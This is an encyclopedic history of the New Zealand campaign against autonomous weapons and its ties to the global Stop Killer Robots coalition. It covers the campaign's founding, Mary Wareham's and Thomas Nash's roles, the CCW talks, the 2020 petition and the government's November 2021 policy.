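# The New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Its Work with the Global Coalition

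## How the New Zealand and global campaigns were set up and connected

The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which uses the Māori name for the country, is a coalition of New Zealand peace, church and human rights groups. Its members want their government to outlaw weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and to work for a treaty against them. The coalition began in April 2013 as the New Zealand wing of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Mary Wareham, a New Zealander at Human Rights Watch, coordinated the international coalition until March 2021. Peace Movement Aotearoa, a networking organisation for the country's peace groups, runs the New Zealand campaign. Most of the public record comes from the two coalitions and their members, so the counts and titles in these sources need checking against one another.

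### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human input. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots". The term covers far more than humanoid machines but excludes ordinary armed drones, because a person watching a screen decides when a drone fires. Some weapons already in service come close to meeting this definition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London* (2013) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence responded to the launch by saying that the navy's Phalanx system can fire automatically at incoming missiles, but that a human operator oversees the whole engagement.

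In its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and by national law. It gave four main reasons. Machines lack the judgment to tell soldiers from civilians, or to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain, and the laws of war require both. Nobody could say whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer should answer for an unlawful killing. States would race each other to build the weapons. And governments that risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily.

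Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued against a ban when he spoke to diplomats in Geneva in May 2014. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), Arkin said that properly developed robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, and so save civilian lives. He thought a ban was premature, but supported a moratorium until states could agree on definitions and on whether the technology would protect civilians.

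In 2013 the campaigners warned of weapons that attack "without any human intervention". By August 2020 the New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) was describing weapons that act "without any meaningful human control". The earlier definition might not cover a weapon if a soldier clicks "approve" on every target a computer offers, but the later one does unless a person understands, judges and answers for each use of force. Most states that spoke at the 2014 meeting endorsed the idea of meaningful human control, Wareham reported, while the United States kept to its own policy term, "appropriate" levels of human judgment.

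Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025) set out what meaningful control would require. Operators would have to know what a system can and cannot do, assess the setting where they intend to use it, and make a real decision to fire instead of assuming that the technology is accurate. The groups' first priority, however, was for a treaty to prohibit any system that targets human beings. It would then require meaningful control over the rest. The global coalition has moved in the same direction. In 2013 it wanted a comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons, but according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, it now seeks a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" them.

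### The treaty body in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. The convention is a framework, and its bans and limits are in protocols attached to it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, which made the CCW an obvious place to try for another early ban. The CCW was also attractive because a ban its members accepted would bind the armies most likely to build autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2014) noted that the treaty's parties include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, as well as Israel and South Korea, which were working on such weapons.

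The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. In November 2013 its 117 member states considered a French proposal to hold a four-day meeting of experts. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* (2013) recalls "a collective sigh of relief" when the chair's gavel came down with no objection. A year later the members, by then 118, had to agree again to continue the talks, as Human Rights Watch's *UN killer robot talks go forward slowly* (2014) recounts. A state that is developing killer robots can therefore attend every meeting and still prevent the talks from becoming negotiations.

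From early on, campaigners avoided committing themselves to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). At their London conference in April 2013, participants in the workshop on international outreach preferred not to choose a forum for treaty negotiations until they had studied the politics. Brian Wood of Amnesty International warned at the conference that a process outside the UN could be very difficult, given which countries were making the weapons. By the end of that year, the coalition held that a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty would do equally well.

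### New York and London, 2012 and 2013

Seven NGOs founded the global coalition at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. They were Human Rights Watch, Article 36 (a British group that works on the harm weapons cause), the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a body of scientists, lawyers and ethicists that had been calling for international action since 2009. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and a Japanese aid group, the Association for Aid and Relief, soon joined them. These nine made up the Steering Committee, which makes the coalition's main decisions. Several of them had worked on the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and they used the same method of building a broad NGO coalition,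 working with a core group of friendly governments, and seeking a treaty.

On 22 April 2013 the Steering Committee held a one-day conference for NGOs at Amnesty International's offices in London. The launch statement put attendance at 60 people from 33 NGOs in ten countries. *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Wareham, 2013) later gave 65 people from 30 groups, which is the better figure because it comes with a list of participants. No New Zealand organisation is on that list. Participants in a workshop on national campaigning saw the new coalition as an umbrella, "with national campaigns under it that each work in their own way", which fairly describes the arrangement New Zealand ended up with.

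The public launch followed on 23 April. It began with a morning news conference, then a talking robot called David Wreckham handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square, and in the afternoon campaigners briefed members of both houses of the British parliament (Article 36, *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London*, 2013).

### The launch in New Zealand

Peace Movement Aotearoa announced the news at home the next day. Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), a press release of 24 April, consists of two paragraphs of its own followed by the whole text of the London statement, without the press contacts and the notes on spokespersons and committee members. The local content was an invitation to join and the names of five first supporters:

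- the Human Rights Foundation
- Pax Christi
- Peace Movement Aotearoa
- The Peace Place
- the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom

Since Peace Movement Aotearoa counted itself, the New Zealand campaign started out as a coordinator and four other groups.

Local and national peace groups set up Peace Movement Aotearoa, which coordinates the New Zealand campaign, in 1981 and registered it as an incorporated society the following year. In its *NGO information for the biennial report of the UN Secretary-General* (2022), the organisation described mailing lists with more than 150 contacts among peace, human rights, church and social justice groups. It also reported coordinating the New Zealand side of five global campaigns, which oppose nuclear weapons, military spending, cluster munitions, landmines and killer robots. Its coordinator, Edwina Hughes, has also led the killer robots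 campaign. The campaign is therefore better understood as part of a general peace organisation's work than as a separate body with its own office.

Other groups joined slowly. Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Killer Robots Campaign and the UN Human Rights Council* (2013) listed a sixth supporter, Quaker Peace and Service, within a month. Christian World Service (CWS), an aid agency, was backing the campaign by September 2021, when its national director, Murray Overton, spoke at the online handover of the campaign's petition to parliament (CWS, 2021). The last known count is from November 2021, when Human Rights Watch (2021) described a national coalition of 11 NGOs, so the New Zealand campaign's size in December 2026 is uncertain.

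The New Zealand coalition's name has changed. *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture* (2021), by the New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, abbreviates the coalition's full name to ANZKRC. By April 2025 the coalition was calling itself Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand (SKRANZ), matching the shorter name that the global coalition had adopted.

### The formal tie, and the claim to be a founder

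The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is formally a member of the global coalition, Stop Killer Robots. It is the only New Zealand entry in the coalition's list of members by country, and the groups within it are not listed separately. In Australia, by contrast, two regional Quaker meetings are members of the global coalition in their own right. New Zealand groups that want to take part sign up with Peace Movement Aotearoa, which deals with the global coalition.

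No New Zealand organisation appears in any recorded line-up of the Steering Committee. The committee had nine member organisations in 2013 and nine in the mid-2025 list in Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*. By October 2026 it had grown to twelve, with Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International joining. New Zealand had an indirect connection in 2013 through the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which sat on the committee and whose Aotearoa section was one of the first five New Zealand supporters. The League was no longer on the committee by 2025.

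Peace Movement Aotearoa nevertheless told the UN Secretary-General in its 2025 submission that it was "a founding member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign". Taken strictly, this does not match the 2013 records. Peace Movement Aotearoa was not among the seven organisations at the New York meeting or the nine on the first Steering Committee. Article 36's *NGO Conference on Killer Robots, London, 22 April 2013*, an invitation sent before the launch, describes "the founding members" as convening the conference and lists the same nine as its hosts.

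The claim may well be true in the loose sense that Peace Movement Aotearoa had joined by the time of the launch. Its release of 24 April 2013 gave the global coalition 22 member NGOs, but no list of them has turned up. Wareham marked 13 of the groups at the London conference as members, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which was not there, makes 14, leaving at least eight unnamed. Peace Movement Aotearoa is a good candidate because it had a national campaign and supporters ready within a day, and the launch statement mentioned New Zealand among the countries where the coalition had contacts. The global coalition's *New Zealand experts weigh in* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015) describes Peace Movement Aotearoa more narrowly, as "co-founder and coordinator" of the New Zealand campaign.

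### Growth, legal status and money

The global coalition has grown more than tenfold since its launch. Its own publications, including Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025), record its size. Two other groups also recorded it between the launch and 2025. AAR Japan, a Steering Committee member, did so in *Attending the experts' meeting in Switzerland* (2014), and Science for Peace, a Canadian peace group, did so in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2020).

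| Date | Organisations | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 22 | 10 | Peace Movement Aotearoa |
| Late 2013 | 48 | 23 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| May 2014 | 51 | 24 | AAR Japan |
| May 2020 | 160 | 66 | Science for Peace |
| End of 2025 | 301 | 76 | Stop Killer Robots |
| October 2026 | more than 300 | more than 75 | Stop Killer Robots |

These figures are counts of entries on a membership list, and an entry can represent one small group or many groups. The Norwegian Peace Council, with 19 organisations under it, and the whole New Zealand coalition are each listed as one entry.

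For several years the global coalition had no administration of its own, and Mines Action Canada handled its money and staff. The coalition registered a Swiss association in 2023 but only began operating through it in August 2025, with a secretariat in Geneva. That year it also widened its mandate from autonomous weapons to other military uses of AI.

It is unclear whether any of the association's money has gone to New Zealand. Its first accounts, to the end of December 2025, show income of about 1.2 million Swiss francs and spending of 68,351 francs on "national program support", with no breakdown by country. Stop Killer Robots reported sponsoring campaigners from ten countries to attend UN meetings in Geneva that year and from sixteen, including Australia, to attend UN consultations in New York. New Zealand was not on either list. The staff whose locations it lists work in Canada, Britain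 and Switzerland. No record has been found of a grant to the New Zealand campaign or a staff post for it, but the campaign may have received help in earlier years, which these accounts don't cover.

Peace Movement Aotearoa reported in 2022 that the New Zealand government's Disarmament Education UN Implementation Fund had paid for part of its disarmament work since 2011, but it did not say how much of the money went to work on killer robots. Hughes, who coordinated the campaign to change New Zealand's policy, had also sat since 2019 on the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control, which advises the government and recommends grants for public education on disarmament.

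## 2013 to early 2021: campaigning while a New Zealander coordinated the global coalition

Mary Wareham had already run disarmament campaigns in New Zealand when she became the global coalition's coordinator in 2012. As coordinator, she pressed her own government in articles, interviews and public talks. The New Zealand campaign organised the talks and based its press releases on texts from the global coalition and Human Rights Watch. In 2013 the government promised a policy on killer robots, but it still had none when Wareham stepped down.

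### Wareham, Nash and the coordinator's job

Wareham grew up in Wellington during the protests against nuclear tests and ship visits. In *The human stopping killer robots*, a 2021 profile from Victoria University of Wellington, she recalled learning from those years that a principled foreign policy comes from public pressure. After a master's degree in political science and a short time as a parliamentary researcher, she moved to Washington in 1996. There she helped Jody Williams coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with Williams.

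Wareham, the global coordinator, had once done much the same work as Edwina Hughes, who led the New Zealand campaign. She joined Human Rights Watch in 1998 and set up Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether countries comply with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she was advocacy director of Oxfam New Zealand from 2006 to 2008 and contributed to the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2015) adds that she coordinated New Zealand's coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions from Wellington between 2007 and 2012, as Peace Movement Aotearoa does now. Wareham also sat on the government's disarmament advisory committee from 2006 to 2012, seven years before Hughes joined it.

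In *Passing the Baton*, her farewell as coordinator, Wareham described starting in October 2012 with no funds, staff, website or endorsers. Commentators mocked the campaign's name, but government officials, some of them serving officers, asked where the campaigners had been.

Much of her job was talking to people who might build, buy or ban the weapons. In *Stay in Command* (2020), a podcast by the Australian disarmament group SafeGround, she recalled questioning American officials in 2013 about the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. In 2019 she met a German defence industry association that, by her account, also wanted a treaty. When she learned that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven, she wrote to ask how the company could guarantee that software searching for objects would not end up searching for people to kill.

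The coalition also had to define "meaningful human control" in terms a treaty could use. Wareham told SafeGround that it would require an informed operator with time to deliberate, and a weapon that behaved predictably, passed on relevant information, and allowed a person to intervene after activation. The treaty would also limit what the weapon could attack, over how large an area and for how long. She preferred "control" to "judgment" or "intervention", which she thought gave the human a weaker role.

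Wareham said in the same interview that like-minded governments, not the coordinator, would choose where states negotiated, and that no committed core group of those governments existed yet. New Zealand had belonged to the core groups behind the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which helps explain why its silence on killer robots bothered her so much.

Thomas Nash, whose organisation Article 36 was one of the coalition's seven founders, is also a New Zealander. According to Massey University's *Disarmament campaigner in social entrepreneur role* (2018), he grew up in Palmerston North and, after university, worked as an assistant in the office of New Zealand's disarmament ambassador in Geneva. He then joined the landmine campaign's Canadian wing, ran the global campaign against cluster bombs, and set up Article 36 in London in 2011 with Richard Moyes. By 2014 he was a member of the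 killer robots campaign's leadership body, according to an interview with him by UNA-UK, Britain's United Nations association.

### A promise of policy, 2013 and 2014

In May 2013 Peace Movement Aotearoa circulated an appeal to endorse the four recommendations of a UN special rapporteur's report on killer robots. On 12 July the foreign minister, Murray McCully, wrote back to the New Zealand campaign that the government had no firm policy yet. He agreed that the issue deserved more thought, and promised that New Zealand would keep attending international discussions and "develop national policy in this area". The campaigners reminded the government of its promise to develop a policy for the next seven years.

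Wareham came to New Zealand in December 2013 and gave public talks in Wellington and Auckland, which Peace Movement Aotearoa organised for the national campaign. A later article by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots mentions the talks in one sentence and does not give venues or attendance figures.

New Zealand made a brief statement at the first CCW talks in Geneva the following May. It called human control a key subject for future work, for both legal and ethical reasons, and recommended more discussion in the CCW and in other bodies such as the UN Human Rights Council.

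The New Zealand campaign marked the meeting with a press release that shared nearly every sentence with the global coalition's. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots issued *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014) in Geneva on 12 May, and the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots issued its own *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014) a day later. Both call on states to start drafting new law and cite a joint statement by 20 Nobel Peace laureates, a call for a ban from 272 experts in 37 countries, and a new Human Rights Watch report on what the weapons would mean for human rights law, which applies in peacetime policing as well as in war.

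The New Zealand editors changed "tomorrow" to "today", added web links, and quoted a little more from the laureates, who called the development of such weapons "unconscionable". They put the right year in the heading, but near the end both versions wrongly date the May 2014 meeting to 2013. The copy on the New Zealand news site Scoop also lacks the global release's list of press contacts, which included Wareham and Nash, whom New Zealand reporters might most have wanted to call.

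The release explained what campaigners around the world wanted. It did not describe New Zealand's position, mention McCully's promise or make any demand of the New Zealand government. At this stage the New Zealand campaign was mainly passing on the global coalition's news.

### "Listening mode" in Geneva and a forum in Wellington, 2015

In April 2015, New Zealand told the second CCW meeting on autonomous weapons that it was in "listening mode". Wareham responded with an article for a blog run by Victoria University's politics department, and Human Rights Watch also published the article. She called New Zealand's silence "an odd show for a nation known for its disarmament leadership". She wrote that no other country with a similar record had been as quiet, except perhaps Belgium. New Zealand's diplomats had not asked whether existing law would allow the weapons, and had said nothing about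 a ban, police or border use, or where the talks should go next.

Wareham could only guess at the reasons. New Zealand's diplomats were short of resources and already busy with nuclear disarmament. In 2011 the government had abolished the post of disarmament minister and recalled the disarmament ambassador from Geneva to Wellington. She also wondered about the influence of Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who opposed a ban and had attracted media interest when he spoke in Auckland and Christchurch that March. Arkin argued that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers. Wareham later told SafeGround that even if engineers could one day build such a robot, armies would have the "stupid" autonomous weapons first.

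The article led to coverage by RNZ, the national broadcaster. In *Activist disappointed by stance on killer robots* (3 May 2015), she said she was "bitterly disappointed" by New Zealand's lack of engagement.

That August, McCully told the *Otago Daily Times* that the technology did not exist yet and that New Zealand would form a view together with other governments once the likely impact was clearer. He said countries also needed a better idea of how to distinguish automated from autonomous weapons.

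McCully's point about the line was fair, because the campaigners said they wanted to ban future weapons but not existing ones, and their treaty would have to distinguish between the two. But states were trying to work out that distinction at the Geneva meetings, and New Zealand had just attended one without contributing. Robert Patman, a politics professor at the University of Otago, told the newspaper that this kind of waiting showed why governments would not reach a treaty if left to themselves, and that he expected "people power" to force them to reach one.

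Patman was one of six New Zealand experts in the article, all of whom supported a ban. Colin Gavaghan, who studied emerging technologies at Otago, shared the coalition's fear that wars would become easier to start. Andrew Colarik of Massey University worried that an enemy could hack the weapons. The global coalition summarised the article on its website under the title *New Zealand experts weigh in*, along with news of a forum in Wellington, so the exchange between the two campaigns went both ways.

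Peace Movement Aotearoa convened the forum, probably in the last week of August 2015. The speakers included Nash and Marnie Lloydd of the New Zealand Red Cross. Killer robots were one of several subjects, and no record of what either speaker said about them has been found. Nash also used the trip to lobby. RNZ's *Campaigner calls on NZ to lead weapons ban* (2015) reports that he met government officials and the foreign affairs spokesperson of the Labour Party, then in opposition. He told RNZ that other states would listen if New Zealand pushed for disarmament, because of its reputation in peacekeeping and humanitarian affairs.

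### New allies and a four-city tour, 2018 and 2019

In February 2018, Jacinda Ardern, prime minister of the Labour-led government, restored the post of disarmament minister, which went to Winston Peters. Nash, who had moved back to New Zealand, saw an opportunity. In *The truly killer app literally kills*, Nash (2018) urged Ardern and Peters to have their negotiators join the countries calling for a ban, and pointed readers to Wareham's campaign.

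Support also came from the technology industry. In May 2018 the AI Forum of New Zealand, an association for the country's artificial intelligence sector, recommended that the government review its position and consider taking a leading role in work towards a treaty. In July the forum and Aeronavics, a New Zealand technology company, signed the American Future of Life Institute's pledge never to take part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons.

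The New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described these developments in a release on 27 August 2018, hours before another CCW meeting opened. This time it wrote the text itself, drawing on *Heed the Call*, a report that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had published six days earlier. It said the global coalition would issue more information from Geneva that evening, but its argument was about New Zealand, which had still not produced the policy McCully promised. Meanwhile, the parliament of Belgium, which Wareham had thought might be as quiet as New Zealand in 2015, had just called for a ban and asked the government to ensure that the Belgian army would never use such weapons.

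The campaign demanded that New Zealand support treaty negotiations starting in 2019 and that it develop a national policy leading to a law against developing, producing or using the weapons.

Wareham returned the next autumn for talks in Christchurch, Dunedin, Wellington and Auckland. AI Forum's *Humanitarian Disarmament* advertised the talks and declared the forum's support for an international ban. Every talk was to cover New Zealand's need for a coherent policy.

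During the tour, the government gave its clearest statement of its position so far. On 16 April 2019, the day of the Christchurch talk, the disarmament minister wrote to the New Zealand campaign that "international law already sets limits" on these weapons. New Zealand would use existing law to make sure people kept meaningful control over them. The government had adopted the campaigners' standard but rejected their main request, a new treaty.

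Wareham answered on 1 May in an article for Human Rights Watch. She wrote that New Zealand had told the latest Geneva meeting that states could develop and use autonomous weapons if the weapons passed a legal review and armies used them lawfully. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to review new weapons in this way, and Nash's organisation takes its name from that article. Wareham objected that the weapons would spread to governments and armed groups that ignore the laws of war, and that restraining them would then be extremely hard. Existing law might bind New Zealand's own army well enough, but it would do little about that danger. A new treaty might not bind those users either, but she hoped to stop the weapons before anyone had them.

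She compared the government's inaction with its record on guns. Six weeks earlier a gunman had killed 50 people at two mosques in Christchurch, and parliament had quickly banned semi-automatic firearms, as an official review had recommended in 1997. She noted that New Zealand was not among the 28 countries that already supported a ban on killer robots. The New Zealand Law Society relayed the article to the country's lawyers in *NZ should prohibit killer robots, says Human Rights Watch*.

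The same morning, she appeared on the radio programme *Nine to Noon*. RNZ's *Deadly tech* (2019) quotes her as saying that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, and that today's armed drones were "just the Model T". She said an agreement could either prohibit the weapons or write the principle of human control into international law.

On 2 May, the day after Wareham's Wellington lecture, parliament's Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee held a hearing on autonomous weapons. According to the New Zealand campaign, committee members repeatedly urged the government to take a principled position. It is unclear whether Wareham spoke at the hearing.

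### How a survey of 97 countries became a New Zealand election issue

On 10 August 2020, Human Rights Watch published *Stopping Killer Robots*, Wareham's review of 97 countries that had publicly stated their views since 2013. The New Zealand campaign issued its own release by early the next afternoon, according to *New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Scoop's dated list of the campaign's statements.

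The release, which Scoop also carried, began with the survey's findings. The vast majority of the 97 countries considered human control critical to a weapon's acceptability and legality. Most wanted a new treaty, and 30 explicitly sought a ban, although China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. The release then turned to New Zealand, which had attended all eight CCW meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2019 without once speaking in support of the states that wanted new law. The government had not developed the policy it promised in 2013, and the campaign saw no progress since the committee hearing.

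The campaign then set out two "priorities for action": a national policy leading to legislation against autonomous weapons, and full support for starting treaty negotiations immediately. New Zealand was in the middle of an election campaign, so the group suggested that voters use the two priorities to question political parties about killer robots. It did not draft any questions, and no party's answer has been found.

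The campaign had already made nearly the same two demands in August 2018, before the survey. The survey added a comparison that made New Zealand look unusual as well as slow. A few weeks later, Wareham told SafeGround that she had written the survey so that people could find out what their own governments had said and done. She said officials act when a minister gets a letter from a member of the public.

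All of this evidence came from one side, since Wareham wrote the survey, coordinated the coalition that wanted a treaty, and supplied the quotations in the New Zealand release. The positions she counted were public statements, which a sceptical reader could check. Whether New Zealand had "no policy" depends more on how "policy" is defined. By 2019 the government had told other states in Geneva, and the campaign in writing, that it considered existing law enough. The worked-out national policy that McCully had promised came only in November 2021.

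By August 2020 the New Zealand campaign listed ten supporting organisations, up from six in May 2013. The additions were the AI Forum, the Anglican Pacifist Fellowship, Christian World Service and the Human Rights Lawyers Association.

### Public events and letters in New Zealand

Campaigners elsewhere staged an action outside the UN in Geneva in August 2018, protested at Berlin's Brandenburg Gate in March 2019, and brought a robot to the UN building in New York that October. No record has turned up of a street event or coordinated day of action in New Zealand from 2013 to early 2021. The documented public events there were all talks and forums.

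| Date | Place | Event | Organisers and hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Wellington and Auckland | Talks by Wareham | Peace Movement Aotearoa |
| August 2015 | Wellington | Forum with Nash and Lloydd | Peace Movement Aotearoa |
| 16 April 2019 | Christchurch | Briefing by Wareham | New Zealand campaign; Christian World Service |
| 17 April 2019 | Dunedin | Forum with Wareham | New Zealand campaign; University of Otago's information science and computer science departments |
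| 1 May 2019 | Wellington | Lecture by Wareham | New Zealand campaign; Centre for Strategic Studies, with the New Zealand Institute for International Affairs |
| 3 May 2019 | Auckland | Lecture by Wareham | New Zealand campaign; University of Auckland's Conflict, Terrorism and Peace Research Group |

The details for 2019 come from the AI Forum's advance notice. The New Zealand campaign put much of its news on Facebook and Twitter, so it may have held smaller events that were recorded only there.

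Records of joint letters are almost as sparse. The campaign corresponded with ministers on behalf of its member groups, and two replies are known, from July 2013 and April 2019. The only open letter found with a list of New Zealand signatories is the 2018 pledge, an American initiative. The global coalition was not yet asking for mass petitions. Wareham said in September 2020 that they would come soon, and the New Zealand campaign presented one to parliament a year later.

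### Wareham's return to New Zealand

Wareham stepped down as coordinator of the global coalition in March 2021 and moved back to New Zealand the same month. She wrote that she had long planned the move and that the pandemic hastened it. She left the coalition, which then had 172 member organisations in 62 countries, to its staff team, and continued as Human Rights Watch's advocacy director for arms. Her return gave the New Zealand campaign an experienced lobbyist at home.

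In 2024 she became deputy director of Human Rights Watch's crisis, conflict and arms division. She probably left in the second half of 2025. The European Leadership Network's *Mary Wareham* lists her under that title beside an article dated 16 June 2025, and Human Rights Watch's *Deputy Director, Arms* invited applications for what looks like the same job by 2 November. By January 2026 Human Rights Watch listed her as a former deputy director. No public record of her activities since then has turned up.

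## 2021 and 2022: the petition, the new government policy and the parliamentary report

When Wareham moved home in March 2021, the New Zealand campaign was three months into a petition asking parliament for a national ban on killer robots and support for a treaty against them. That November the government gave up its view that existing law was enough and committed to seeking a treaty. Its new policy did not include a national ban, and a parliamentary committee later only partly supported the petition's request for one.

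### The petition

The campaign launched the "Act Now on Killer Robots" petition on 10 December 2020, Human Rights Day. According to the campaign's account two years later, the petitioners asked the House of Representatives to "enact legislation to prohibit the development, production and use" of lethal autonomous weapons in New Zealand. They also asked the House to urge the government to support negotiations on a treaty that would keep meaningful human control over the use of force by prohibiting such weapons.

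This was blunter than the mix of bans and regulation that campaigners were asking for by late 2021.

The campaign moved the petition handover online because of a Covid-19 lockdown, according to the notice listed by Scoop. Phil Twyford, the minister for disarmament and arms control, received the petition over Zoom on 29 September 2021. The campaign says it was presented to parliament the next day.

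The sources consulted do not give the number of signatures. The campaign would probably have publicised a large total, but a small one would not have stopped the petition, because New Zealand's parliament hears almost any petition. RNZ's *No matter what, any petition to parliament gets heard* (2022) reports that a new specialist committee had already dealt with 226 petitions during that parliamentary term.

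### Help from churches and others

Christian World Service left the fullest record of what a member group contributed. The aid agency was founded by several churches, including the Anglican, Methodist and Presbyterian, so it could readily reach their congregations. According to Christian World Service (2021), its director, Murray Overton, told the online handover that there were already "too many ways to kill and maim people". He said the world had spent almost US$2 trillion on militaries the year before, and asked for immediate action for New Zealand, its Pacific neighbours and the world. The agency had also promoted the issue in its resources for Peace Sunday, when churches hold services on peace. It then wrote up the handover for *Touchstone*, the Methodist Church of New Zealand's newspaper.

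Christian World Service offered churches some material from abroad. Its web page for supporters, *Stop Killer Robots*, links to a World Council of Churches campaign guide that gives theological reasons for a ban. The agency's partner churches belong to the World Council, an international body. On the same page, the agency links to *Immoral Code*, a short film by the global coalition, and suggests talking to an MP, raising the subject at church, or joining the New Zealand campaign's mailing list for news from Peace Movement Aotearoa. How many congregations used this material is unknown, and no record of a New Zealand screening of the film has turned up.

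Other groups helped with events and submissions. The Disarmament and Security Centre's *Next Disarm Kōrero* (2021) advertised an online discussion on 2 June 2021 between Edwina Hughes of the New Zealand campaign and Jeremy Moses, an associate professor at the University of Canterbury, on why these weapons are hard to regulate. Artificial intelligence researchers backed the petition with an open letter, and young people backed it with a "Youth Call for Action". Eight NGOs and individuals, including Christian World Service, made submissions. By the campaign's account, every supporting submission stressed the urgent need for action within New Zealand.

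The appointed members of the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control also made a submission. Hughes was on the committee, so its support was not fully independent of the campaign.

### Twyford's consultation and the opinion survey

Twyford spent 2021 consulting on a policy. Human Rights Watch credited him with driving the work forward, and listed his conversations with New Zealand's main allies, speeches at universities, an expert symposium in April, and a youth consultation. He also sought industry's views. Tech New Zealand's *Forming New Zealand's policy approach to autonomous weapons systems* invited AI companies to discuss with him whether regulation could affect their products, how much human control was ethically acceptable, how to protect innovation, and how to stop others from using New Zealand technology for harm.

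In a lecture at the University of Otago, Twyford said the government opposed all autonomous weapons in principle but had to compromise in practice, though there was "a line which shouldn't be crossed". *Peace-loving Professor Pans Parliamentarian for Lukewarm Take on KILLER ROBOTS*, a report in the student magazine Critic, mocked him for being keen on disarmament as long as other countries did it. The New Zealand campaign soon made a similar complaint, more politely, about the lack of a national law.

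In August 2021 he hosted a "Dialogue on Autonomous Weapons Systems and Human Control" at parliament, with speakers from the New Zealand Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and other groups. He warned against delegating warfare to machines and cited a recent survey showing wide public opposition to the weapons and strong support for government action to ban or limit them.

This was almost certainly the survey that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) commissioned that year to inform the policy, as MFAT's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* records. Human Rights Watch reports that the polling company Colmar Brunton questioned 2,000 New Zealanders and that 72 percent opposed the use of autonomous weapons. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every group by gender, age, ethnicity, location, income and education, but opposition was higher among women (81 percent) than men (62 percent). The wording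 of the question has not been found, and it could have affected the result greatly, since people may feel differently about a ship's defence against missiles than about a machine that hunts people.

Wareham, who had criticised the government's silence since 2015, now said that New Zealand's leadership could be "a total catalyst for action". The global coalition listed Twyford's commitment among its "key actions and achievements".

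Moses and two University of Canterbury colleagues, Geoffrey Ford and Sian Troath, were more doubtful. Reporting both responses in The Conversation that month, they described the government's position as "conservative and watchful" and saw little evidence that public opinion would change it. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in military robotics and AI, and if New Zealand led a movement against such systems, its forces might lose their place in joint exercises. New Zealand companies and universities were also working on computer vision, robotics and swarms, which foreign armies could use in weapons. The three academics thought a national law of the kind Hughes proposed would conflict with the same interests, though it might expose a lack of serious commitment in the government's position. They wanted the government to first find out what New Zealand's researchers and defence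 partners were developing.

### What the government agreed to in November 2021

Three months later the government adopted a policy that went further than the academics had expected. A cabinet committee chaired by Jacinda Ardern approved it on 16 November 2021, with Twyford present, and he announced it on 30 November. The minute of the decision, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), commits New Zealand to:

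- advocate a legally binding instrument, and support guidelines, declarations or norms in the meantime
- seek an express ban on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal or ethical requirements
- seek controls on other autonomous weapons, to ensure sufficient human control or oversight throughout a weapon's life
- support efforts to strengthen the existing process for reviewing new weapons
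- seek a leading role in building a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups, within the CCW and in any other credible forum

All of these commitments concern international rules. The policy contains no New Zealand law against developing, making or using the weapons, and no ban on weapons that target people. Its standard is "sufficient" human control or oversight, while the campaigners ask for "meaningful" control.

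The new policy committed New Zealand to seeking a ban on some autonomous weapons and controls on the others. News reports could make it sound stricter than that. RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021) described a treaty "banning the use of killer robots", and Human Rights Watch wrote of a "decision to commit to a ban".

The ministers had practical reasons for this approach. They saw a spectrum from existing, acceptable systems to future weapons entirely outside human control, with the risks generally rising along it, and they wanted different rules for different points on it. They also noted that some autonomous weapons offered military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them. One purpose of the new rules was "to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits".

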